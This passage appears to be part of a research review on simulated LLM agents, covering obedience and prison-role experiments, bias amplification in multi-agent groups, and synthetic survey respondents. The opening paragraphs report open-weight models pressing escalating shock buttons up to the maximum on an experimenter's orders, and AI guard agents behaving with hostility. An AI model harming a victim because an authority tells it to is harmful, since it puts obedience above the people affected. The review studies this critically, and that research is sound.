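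*Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* (2026) adapted Milgram's obedience experiment by putting 11 open-weight models in the role of the person giving the shocks, while a program played the experimenter and the victim with prewritten lines. The models could press 12 buttons of increasing strength. Each model ran 30 trials in each of eight conditions, for 2,640 runs in total. Most models reached or approached the last button, even though some expressed distress on the way.

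Recall of Milgram's experiment could explain much of this compliance, because the roles and some of the experimenter's lines come from it. It explains less well why compliance differed between conditions. In some conditions, the researchers deleted a model's own comments from the conversation history and kept only its decisions to press or refuse. The models then became more likely to continue, although the scenario was the same. The researchers suspect that a model tends to continue a pattern of actions in its prompt, and that its earlier doubts help interrupt the pattern.

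The overall level of obedience is less reliable. When a refusal did not follow the required format, the program discarded it and asked again, and the model sometimes complied on the second attempt. These retries therefore produced some of the recorded obedience.

A comparable test of the prison result would keep the difference in power but move the agents to a setting not associated with a famous experiment. If the hostility disappeared, it probably depended on ideas about prisons. Another test would keep the prison but remove the guard's instruction to prevent rebellion. If the hostility disappeared then, the instruction was the more likely cause.

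### Newer models

The published version of the study by Campedelli and colleagues (2025) added OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1, bringing the total to 2,400 conversations. Without Mixtral and Mistral, 1,600 remained, including the other models' failed conversations. GPT-4.1 mostly kept to its role. According to FBK, the estimated effects of abusive and respectful guards were still about 25 and 12 points, and hostility still appeared in the blank condition. A stronger model therefore mostly solved the role-keeping problem without changing the main result, but the same team ran this extension with the same design.

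The one apparent outside repetition is a preprint that reports large differences between guards and prisoners in GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. *Algorithmic Authority* (2026) is not reliable enough to count as confirmation. For GPT-5.1, it gives average severity scores of 6.84 for guards and 3.12 for prisoners, with standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.89. The standardised difference should then be

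(6.84 − 3.12) / √((1.27² + 0.89²) / 2) ≈ 3.4,

but the reported value is 2.89. The preprint also dates its GPT-5.1 runs to September 2025, two months before OpenAI released the model.

The design has problems even if the numbers are correct. Each agent responded to scripted situations, never to another agent. The severity scale gives points for orders and threats of punishment, which guards can issue and prisoners usually can't, so guards would tend to score higher even without any cruelty. There still seems to be no sound independent replication with 2026 models.

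## What repeated interaction adds

In the experiments with guards and bosses, the effect of a role was present from the start of a conversation and then held steady or faded slightly. In other experiments, stereotypes grew from round to round or appeared among agents that had seemed to have none. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers use the word "amplification" for different processes.

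### Transmission, amplification and emergence

In transmission, agents pass on a bias that some of them already have. Suppose that 55% of a large group of agents assume an unnamed nurse is a woman. If every agent copies one randomly chosen agent in each round, individual agents change their answers but the share stays at about 55%.

In amplification, feedback makes the bias larger. Suppose each agent instead asks three random agents and adopts the majority answer. If p is the current share, the next share is the probability that at least two of the three assume a woman:

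p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Starting from 55%, the share rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83% and, after six rounds, 92%.

Emergence means that a group shows a bias its members do not show when tested alone. The majority rule can produce this only by chance. If groups start at exactly 50–50, random fluctuations will push some towards "woman" and others towards "man". If every group goes the same way, something in the agents must favour that answer, even if testing them alone did not reveal it.

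Transmission is the easiest of these processes to produce. Despite its title, *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) mainly demonstrates transmission. Its neutral agents moved towards persistently biased sources, and moved further when the sources were more biased.

### Agents that represent social groups

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, asked groups of four agents multiple-choice questions that gave no basis for choosing a person other than a stereotype. One question describes an office outing for drinks and asks which colleague got drunk. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and each of the other two options blames someone because of nationality.

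Each agent represented one of the groups in the question, an unrelated group or no group. The agents were prompted to cooperate, debate or compete, and they exchanged answers and reasons for up to four rounds. For questions from the bias test BBQ, the table gives the share of GPT-4.1 mini conversations that ended without a stereotyped answer.

| Setting | Groups in the question | Unrelated groups | No groups |
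|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Four agents cooperating | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents debating | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Four agents competing | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues read the lower figures for groups as a sign that communication can amplify bias. But by their definition, a conversation fails if any agent gives a stereotyped answer, and four agents have four chances to give one. In the first column, a single agent gives a stereotyped answer 13.6% of the time. If four such agents never communicated, at least one would give a stereotyped answer between 13.6% and 54.4% of the time, depending on how often they failed on the same questions. The failure rates for cooperation (15.7%) and debate (22.4%) both fall within that range, so neither shows that communication added bias.

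Competition spoiled 73.3%, which is too many to explain in this way. But the competitive prompt included an instruction to advocate "your group's answer", and the correct answer favours no group, so the instruction may have affected the result more than the conversation itself did. With unrelated groups or no groups, the results even for competing agents stayed within the range that silent agents could produce.

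Conversations also stayed free of stereotypes more often when agents could see fewer messages. With five cooperating agents on Llama 3.1 70B, 70.7% of conversations stayed free of stereotypes when every agent read all the others' messages, compared with 83.9% when the agents formed a chain. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o mini (81.8% compared with 86.9%).

New stereotypes appeared mostly in the first round of communication and then became rare. Some of this decline follows from the definition, because each conversation counts as a new case only once, at its first stereotyped answer. If 70% of conversations reach that point in the first round, at most 30% can do so later. The bias persisted without spreading further, as the number of agents giving stereotyped answers mostly held steady after the first round.

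The largest increase that Nguyen and colleagues report, more than threefold, came from Qwen 2.5 7B under competition. This result is difficult to interpret because the model, when it answered alone and represented one of the groups in the questions, gave stereotyped answers to 64% of the same questions, and a share of 64% cannot triple. Either the agents' first answers must have differed from those of a lone agent, or the average must give extra weight to conversations that started with few stereotyped answers.

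### Feedback along a chain

It is easier to see how agents build on one another's reasons when they answer in a chain. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) adapted 70 scenarios from an Anthropic bias test. In each one, agents had to choose between three people of different ages, genders and races, for example to decide who should have priority for an organ transplant. Each agent divided 100% between the three candidates and explained its choice. The next agent read the question and all the earlier reasoning, then did the same.

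The researchers measured how unequal each division was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when one candidate gets everything. For three shares it equals the largest minus the smallest. A split of 60–20–20 scores 0.4 and one of 70–20–10 scores 0.6, so moving ten points from the last candidate to the first makes the measured bias 1.5 times as large. (The paper's own example divides by a different constant and gives 0.267 and 0.400, but the ratio is the same.)

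The average score rose along chains of four agents in all eight models. Giving the agents professions such as doctor and lawyer, or task roles such as analyst, did not stop the rise. An agent assigned to reflect on the earlier answers lowered the score in some models, but the score rose again at the next agent. The chosen candidates tended to be younger, female or Black.

However, an uneven split is weak evidence of prejudice, because age can be a legitimate consideration in a transplant. An agent that has read several arguments for one candidate also has some reason to be more confident. The rising scores show that successive agents strengthen an initial preference, whether or not it came from prejudice.

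Amplification can also depend on who makes the final decision. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would fail a course, and secretly told some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. In the most elaborate version, one agent explained the data, another made a prediction, and a conventional statistical program made its own. A judge agent decided only when the two predictions disagreed.

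With Gemini 3, a bias in favour of women shifted the predicted failure rates by 7.7 percentage points when only the predicting agent had it, 10.3 when only the explaining agent did and 0.8 when only the judge did. These shifts add up to 18.8 points, but biasing all three agents together shifted the rates by 36.6. The judge's bias had little effect until the other agents' bias created more disagreements for the judge to settle.

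Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but their figures for the other models don't support that. In the same test, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (9.0 against 18.4), DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.6. It was larger for GPT-5.4 (10.3 against 7.0), but the margins of error were almost as large as the difference.

### A workplace with numbered agents

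*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) simulated a workplace in which agents were identified only by number. In each round, every agent received a random task from a job such as data scientist, manager, rehabilitation counsellor or janitor. Every task had an 80% chance of success, whichever agent did it. The program announced the results, and the agents then talked in pairs, in small groups or to everyone. At the end, they assessed which jobs suited each of their colleagues.

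Within a single run, agents came to link particular colleagues strongly with particular jobs. Averaged over all runs, these links nearly disappeared, because agent 3 might become the data scientist in one run and the janitor in another. Each agent's reputation therefore depended on chance successes and failures.

In some runs, a boss agent then took over and assigned tasks based on everything that had happened so far. Guo and Xu measured the strength of the links by multiplying the largest category's share of the total score by the logarithm of the number of categories. With their four job categories, this index runs from 0.35 for an even spread to 1.39 for complete concentration. It averaged about 0.7 with random assignment and about 0.9 with a boss, and the gap widened in longer runs. Agents also agreed more about one another when there was a boss.

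A boss can preserve a reputation that an agent gained by luck. If an agent succeeds at its first data task and the boss keeps giving it data tasks, it will build up a long record of success, and nobody will find out that the other agents would have done just as well. Guo and Xu took this idea from research on people by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, who argue that stereotypes can form because people have something to lose by trying out the alternatives.

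The random condition is weaker evidence. An agent that receives four random tasks, each drawn from four equally likely categories, will on average have 53% of them in its most frequent category, and even an accurate summary of that record would score 0.74 on the index. The study also did not separate the effect of talking from that of reading the results. A language model that searched the logs for stereotypes found them in 98–100% of cases for every model family, with or without a boss, so this measure can't show what made the stereotypes stronger.

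Calling these beliefs stereotypes is also questionable, because a stereotype applies to a group and the belief that agent 3 is good with data is one agent's reputation. To check for bias from training, Guo and Xu ran the workplace again with agents that had a name, an age, a gender and a description of their appearance. This time the links remained after averaging, because the models' existing associations favoured the same people across runs. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist, while the lowest link between any person and any job was 0.06.

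### Neutral agents in a biased group

The naming game is a better example of emergence, because different groups tend to settle on the same name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used groups of 24 agents with no assigned identities, each remembering only its last five meetings.

The researchers tracked the bias in Llama 3.1 70B across repeated meetings in which agents chose between two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They chose it 48.7% of the time in the second meeting and 56.3% in the third, and the groups eventually settled on M. Even groups that started in complete agreement on Q switched to M without outside pressure.

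The cause was an uneven reaction to failure. When agents had tried both M and Q and failed to match their partner each time, those that had tried M first went back to it in 85% of cases, while those that had tried Q first went back to it in only 45%. More agents then met partners who said M, which gave M more successes and made it still more common.

The group's bias therefore has a source in the individual agents, but a test that gives each agent an empty memory will not detect it. The researchers found it by giving single agents different histories. The bias is emergent only relative to tests without a history of interactions, but this is still a practical problem because developers usually test models this way.

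Barrie and Törnberg object that the program makes agreement trivial, because it narrows an agent's options to the word that last succeeded. But Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their reply that such a rule treats both letters alike, so it cannot explain why the agents settle on M rather than Q.

### The effect of group size

A larger study by an overlapping team replaced the letters with words that have a social meaning. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pairs, such as "man" and "woman", on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. The agents again had no identities and remembered five meetings. With two words, only 1,365 memories are possible, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory. They then simulated large groups from these probabilities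 without calling the models again. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

Interaction had different effects on different pairs. In groups of 24 Llama agents:

- An initial preference for "Mexican" over "American" became stronger.
- Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
- Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone tended to settle on "gay". This reversal appeared only in groups of six or more.

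The direction also depended on the model. Individual agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups made the outcome more predictable. The table shows the share of groups of GPT-4o agents that chose "African" over "White", counting only groups that reached agreement.

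| Agents in the group | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

A biased coin behaves in a similar way. If it lands on heads 56% of the time, heads will win about 59% of contests of three tosses but almost every contest of a thousand. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group luck mostly cancels out and a small, consistent preference decides it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". The exceptions were "old" or "young" and "less" or "more", on which large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree.

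The social words make these results look more like prejudice than they are. An agent that picks "African" is guessing what its partner will pick, not expressing a view about Africans. Flint and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from a conflict with human values. The study provides strong evidence that a test with 10 agents may not predict how 1,000 will behave, but it does not provide strong evidence that large groups would treat anyone worse.

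Group size made little difference in a more ordinary chat. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) gave agents strong political views and let them talk only to agents with the same views. Conservative agents still often began to express liberal positions, usually within a few messages, while the opposite shift was rare. When Mixtral agents discussed climate change, the shift from conservative to liberal positions occurred in 92% of chats between two agents, 96% with five and 86% with ten.

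All these agents started with the same model's leanings, so even two were enough to reveal them. In many cases only one of two agents drifted, so agreement with a partner cannot have started the drift. The harness may have sustained it by writing each new opinion that a classifier detected into the agent's prompt. The choice of classifier also affected the asymmetry. In 50 of the liberal chats about climate change, the original classifier found no shifts to the conservative side, while a second classifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found them in 30%.

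In the chat-room experiment, characters' messages became more alike when there were more than four speakers, but the number of turns each speaker had also changed with group size, so group size itself may not be the cause.

### A year on Chirper

Chirper.ai is a social network where every account is an agent. People write a backstory for each account, and the agent then chooses what to post and whom to follow. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The platform ran on ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), so the agents were far weaker than current ones.

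Agents' posts became less like their backstories over time, while the similarity between connected agents' posts increased about sixfold in a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that never had a backstory. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one, so Hashemi and Macy tracked similarity from the moment two agents connected to separate this preference from later influence.

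The increase is consistent with agents influencing their neighbours, but it would also occur if every agent on the platform drifted towards the same style. The study also found that a detector of AI-written text recognised the posts more easily over time, which makes such a drift plausible. Hashemi and Macy call their evidence descriptive and do not claim to have shown a cause.

The backstories still mattered. A program trained to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative scored 64 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) with the backstory alone, and 69 when it also had the neighbours' posts and opinions. The study did not measure stereotypes about social roles, so it cannot show whether an agent playing a nurse began to act more like a stereotypical one. If anything, the drift away from the backstories suggests that an assigned identity may weaken over months of use.

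### Why some biases fade and others grow

The studies differ in what the agents are, what they remember and what counts as bias.

| Study | Identity of the agents | What an agent could draw on | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Social groups, or none | Other agents' latest answers and reasons | Spreads in the first round, then mostly holds |
| Li, Gao and Wang | None, or professions and tasks | All earlier reasoning in the chain | Grows along the chain |
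| Guo and Xu | Numbers; demographic profiles in a check | Results and messages from earlier rounds | Stronger with a boss, especially in long runs |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | None | Last five meetings | Appears by the third meeting, then grows |
| Flint and colleagues | None | Last five meetings | Can strengthen, appear or reverse |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | Political views | The whole chat | Appears within a few messages |
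| Hashemi and Macy | Backstories for most | Past posts and actions | Backstory fades; neighbours grow alike |

The task is probably the main explanation. The naming game rewards agents for matching, so any small imbalance tends to grow until everyone agrees. A question with a neutral correct answer creates no such pressure, so an agent can keep giving that answer whatever the others write. The experiments on bosses and subordinates also didn't reward agreement, which may be why the effects of rank faded slightly over the turns.

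When an agent with decision power, such as a boss, believes a colleague is suited to one job, its decisions change that colleague's record, which later assessments use as evidence. The same belief in an agent without that power leaves the record unchanged.

In the naming game, an agent's only reason to prefer one word is its short memory of matches and failures. On Chirper, by contrast, an agent's growing record of posts can weaken the backstory's influence on its next post.

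None of these studies measured whether repeated interaction makes an agent play its own social role in a more stereotyped way. The naming-game agents had no roles, and Nguyen and colleagues scored answers about other people. Guo and Xu came closest with their simulated workplace of agents with demographic profiles, but they used it to check their starting conditions and reported averages over whole runs. Comparing those runs round by round would show whether the other agents assessed Andrew He as a data scientist from the beginning or came to do so as they worked together.

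## How simulated groups differ from real ones

Researchers compare simulated groups with real ones by putting the same questions to people and to agents with matching personas. The differences between the simulated groups can be larger or smaller than those between the real groups, and the members of each simulated group can answer more alike than real members do.

### Variance explained

One number responds to both errors. Variance explained is the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups:

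variance explained = between-group variance / total variance.

The total variance in answers is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. Eta-squared (η²) is the between-group variance divided by the total. It is 0 when every group has the same average answer and 1 when a person's group completely determines their answer.

Take two groups of equal size that rate their trust in the local council from 1 to 5. The real groups average 2.9 and 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Both averages lie 0.1 from the overall average of 3, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and

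real people: 0.01 / (0.01 + 1²) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose that simulated members of the same groups average 2.5 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4:

simulated people: 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.25 / 0.41 ≈ 61%.

The gap between the simulated groups is five times too large (exaggeration), and the spread within each group is less than half what it should be (flattening). The table shows the effect each error would have on its own.

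| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.9 and 3.1 | 1 | 1% |
| Exaggeration only | 2.5 and 3.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Flattening only | 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Both | 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.4 | 61% |

Simulated groups can be too far apart, and the members of each group can be too alike. These errors compound each other, so researchers need the groups' averages and spreads to tell how much each error contributes to a high figure for the difference between groups.

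If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the more trusting group gives the higher rating 56% of the time among real people and 96% of the time among simulated ones, assuming the answers roughly follow a bell curve. Both populations have an overall average of exactly 3, so a researcher who checks only that average will miss this difference.

Some researchers also use "flattening" to describe simulated differences between groups that are too small. "Compression" is a clearer word for that error, because differences between groups can shrink without any loss of variety within a group.

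### Politics and confidence in banks

*When Synthetic Users Fail* found the exaggerated link between political views and attitudes to gender roles by applying this measure to two large surveys. The General Social Survey supplied 10 questions that Americans answered between 2016 and 2024, and the World Values Survey supplied 16 questions from 63 countries. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small and a large version of Llama 3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For about 100 respondents per question, the researchers gave the model the person's demographics and asked it for either a single answer or the probability of each possible answer.

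Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks. The share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranged from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Among simulated Americans, political views explained up to about 67% of the variation, depending on the model.

Banks are an extreme case. On the American survey, the simulated figure exceeded the human one by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points across combinations of question and demographic trait, depending on the model and the type of prompt. But the error was consistent. When Sonnet gave single answers to the World Values Survey, the excess was statistically significant in 31 of 32 combinations.

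Larger models did no better. With single answers, the larger model in each family had the higher median excess on both surveys. The small Llama exceeded the human figure on the World Values Survey by 3 points and the large one by 14. But the small model was also less accurate, and random mistakes add variation within groups, which lowers the variance explained. Its smaller excess therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it understood people better.

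The researchers also tested whether the models could predict individuals' answers, and compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table and the best model were both right 58.9% of the time, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%.

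The table has an advantage because the researchers built it from other people's answers to the same questions. Nobody can build such a table for a question that no survey has asked. But the comparison is fair for anyone who already has the survey data, and for them the persona adds nothing to what the demographics alone would predict.

Reversing the order of the answer options, which shouldn't matter, also changed about 10% of the two Claude models' answers on the American survey, while repeating the same prompt changed only 1–3%. The wording of the prompt may have encouraged stereotyping too, because the instruction was to predict the person's answer "based only on this profile", and the profile contained only demographics.

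### Personas built from real individuals

Simulated respondents can misrepresent public opinion even when their profiles include more personal detail. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared high-quality opinion polls with the answers of digital twins, which are simulated respondents each built from data about one real person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

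Groups can't differ much on a question that almost everyone answers the same way, so those two results can't both hold for the same question. The twins must have been too divided on some questions and too uniform on others.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, compared full personas with summaries, demographics alone and empty personas. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins' answers correlated better with their human counterparts' answers than demographic personas' did, but the correlations were modest. One reason was stereotyping, in which a woman's twin answered like an average woman rather than like the woman it was modelled on. The twins were also more accurate for people with high education and income, more optimistic about technology than people, and too rational.

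An earlier experiment, listed in the research overview *AI-generated survey data*, looks more encouraging. In this 2024 study by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o simulated 1,052 people with a normalised accuracy of 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the simulation matched people's answers as well as people matched their own when they repeated the survey.

Twins can be highly accurate even when their answers correlate only modestly with those of the people they simulate. If 80% of people agree with a statement, twins that always agree will be right for 80% of them, but their answers contain no information about who disagrees. To judge whether a twin represents an individual, a researcher has to know how much more accurate it is than always giving the most common answer.

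### An early measure of caricature

Multiple-choice answers show a character's opinions but not how it talks. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to detect caricature in free text. It defines a caricature as text that differs recognisably from what a person with no specified identity would write (individuation) and exaggerates what is typical of the persona at the expense of the topic.

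For individuation, they trained a program to tell the persona's texts from those of a character described only as "a person". If the program did no better than chance, there was no caricature. For exaggeration, they had the model write two more sets of texts: one by the unspecified person on the topic, and one by the persona with no topic at all. The words that distinguish these two sets define a line with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. If x is the average position of the texts under test on that line, then

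exaggeration = (x − x_topic) / (x_persona − x_topic),

where x_topic is the position of the unspecified person's texts and x_persona that of the texts with no topic. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that it writes as if its identity were the topic. If the two reference positions are 0.1 and 0.5 and the persona's texts average 0.3, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

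Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 personas in GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them. In simulated forum posts, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity, while the person with no specified identity wrote about computers. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, perhaps because a vague topic gives the model less to write about, so it relies more on the persona.

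The measure misses some stereotypes. The "woman" persona had one of the lower scores, yet its texts contained domestic clichés. For example, one simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner when the prompt set no topic.

The score also uses no human data, so it would be the same even if real nonbinary people mentioned their identity in posts about computers as often as the persona does. A high score shows that the persona has displaced the topic, but showing that this is unrealistic requires a comparison with real people.

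### Portraits by outsiders

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. The 16 identities covered race, gender, age, disability and combinations of these, such as Black women. All nine questions required free-text answers.

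Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to, such as a white person answering as a Black person. The researchers could then test whether a model playing a member of a group sounds more like the group or like outsiders imitating it. They used six measures of similarity on each of the four models.

One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in the United States today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white personas, 18 for personas with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary personas. The six measures analyse the same texts, so these results are weaker evidence than separate experiments would be.

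Results varied with the question. On two questions where identity was relevant but not the subject, including one about immigration, white personas sounded like outsiders in 15 of 48 comparisons, compared with 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women. There was no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, because the persona barely changed the answers.

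When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might well say this, but a blind person with an opinion on immigration has little reason to begin there.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that simulated members of a group varied less than real ones. They trace both problems to how models learn from text, including the fact that text rarely records who wrote it.

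Sounding like an outsider is a separate error from exaggerating group differences. A simulation could get the size of the difference between two groups right and still have their members give reasons that only outsiders would attribute to them.

### Inkblots and abstract art

Models' training data contains a great deal about what each group supposedly thinks about immigration. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) instead used abstract paintings and Rorschach inkblots, which have no settled meaning. Three hundred people looked at some of the pictures and wrote down three objects, three concepts and an emotion that came to mind. Others predicted what members of a group would write. The groups were Republicans and Democrats, men and women, introverts and extroverts, city and country people, and morning and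 night people.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 did both tasks. In the first, the prompt gave the model a persona, such as "You are a Republican". In the second, the prompt was a question about what Republicans would see. Both models also served as classifiers, predicting which of two groups each word list came from. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five pairs of groups and both classifiers.

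| Source of the words | Own associations | Predictions about a group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.0–60.0% | 57.4–79.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5–82.8% | 71.0–99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55.6–83.6% | 71.5–97.2% |

People's own associations revealed almost nothing about their group. The predictions people made about groups were somewhat stereotyped, but the models' predictions were usually far more stereotyped.

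In the column for the models' first-person answers, the highest figures all come from introverts and extroverts. Without that pair, GPT-4o mini's range falls to 50.5–64.7% and Llama's to 55.6–72.9%. GPT-4o mini's simulated Republicans and Democrats saw nearly the same things. Within each group, however, the models' answers varied less than people's in both tasks, even at higher temperatures. The first-person answers therefore showed flattening with little exaggeration, while the predictions showed both.

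Since the classifiers were language models, they probably relied on the differences that stereotypes predict. They might have missed any unexpected difference between real Republicans and Democrats. The figures near 50% for humans are therefore good evidence that people don't fit the stereotypes, but weaker evidence that the groups see the pictures the same way.

The contrast between the two tasks may help explain the results on banks. *When Synthetic Users Fail* also asked the models for a prediction about somebody, so it may have measured their beliefs about conservatives more than how they behave when playing one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found large differences between racial groups when the models answered open questions in character. However, those questions were about the person's own life, and an identity gives a model more to write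 about there than when the question is about an inkblot.

### Differences that come out too small

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics including health, crime and education. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and compressed them on others, so a researcher could not correct the results by shrinking all the gaps. The models also rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question.

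The models' answers for each group were less accurate overall than simply giving every group the survey's average answer. The worked example shows how this can happen. Giving both groups the average of 3 would be wrong by 0.1 for each, while the simulated averages of 2.5 and 3.5 are wrong by 0.4. In general, suppose that the real gap between two equal groups is g, and that a simulation has the right overall average but a gap of k × g. The error for each group is then

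|k − 1| × g / 2,

compared with g / 2 for the average answer. The simulation does better only if k is between 0 and 2. Once it more than doubles the real gap, or puts the groups in the wrong order, it would have been better to ignore the groups.

Errors were larger for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Peng and colleagues' twins also represented people with more education and higher incomes better, even though the twins were given far more personal detail.

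On some questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Earlier results fit this pattern. Van der Linden and colleagues' models mostly left out the pay gap between men and women, and two of the three models in Suresh's experiment gave students from poor and rich families identical mathematics scores. Models may exaggerate the differences that people often write about, such as political opinions, and overlook those that follow from people's circumstances. This is a guess, and none of these studies set out to test it.

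The choice of model also matters. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and three models did the same task with matching personas. People rated neutral headlines most accurate, followed by those that favoured their own side, then those that favoured the other side.

| Respondents | Rating drop for own side's headlines | Rating drop for other side's headlines | Gap |
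|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.97 | 1.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of the partisan gap, Gemma reduced it to about a third and Llama showed none. In a second part of the experiment, half of the participants saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline's accuracy. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 16.8% in Llama's. Gemma erred in both directions, making partisans too similar in their ratings and too different in their reactions to the label.

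GPT-5.2's results are among the best evidence that a simulation can get group differences about right. In this experiment the strongest model was clearly the most accurate, whereas in *When Synthetic Users Fail* the larger models exaggerated more. The two small models here may have been too weak for the task, and three models are too few to separate the effects of size and training.

### Good averages from distorted groups

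Many of the encouraging results concern whole populations. When the models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* gave probabilities instead of single answers, the distance between their overall distribution on the American survey and the human one was only 0.01 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. But the same models, with the same prompts, exaggerated the influence of demographics.

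*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that an older version of ChatGPT gave average answers very similar to those in the American National Election Studies. But the results no longer matched when the researchers used a standard statistical analysis to estimate how demographics relate to people's warmth towards various groups. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of these estimates were wrong, and many of those had the wrong sign.

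A simulated sample can match the overall average of a real one and still be wrong about subgroups, because the errors cancel out. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the outcome, found that its synthetic samples came within four points of the human result on familiar political questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives an average error of 10 points for subgroups and a maximum of 30. Some of that error must be due to chance, since a survey with only 30 members of a group has a margin of error of about 18 points for that group even when every respondent is human.

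Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the model predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of President Trump. Its overall approval figure was still close to the real one, so it must have made a similar number of errors in the other direction. On a less familiar question about zoning rules for housing, the model got even the most common answer wrong and produced almost no "don't know" responses.

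Familiar questions are easier for models to answer partly because the usual answers are in their training data. An election that has not yet happened is a stricter test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The polling averages were not very accurate either, and 14 races are a small sample.

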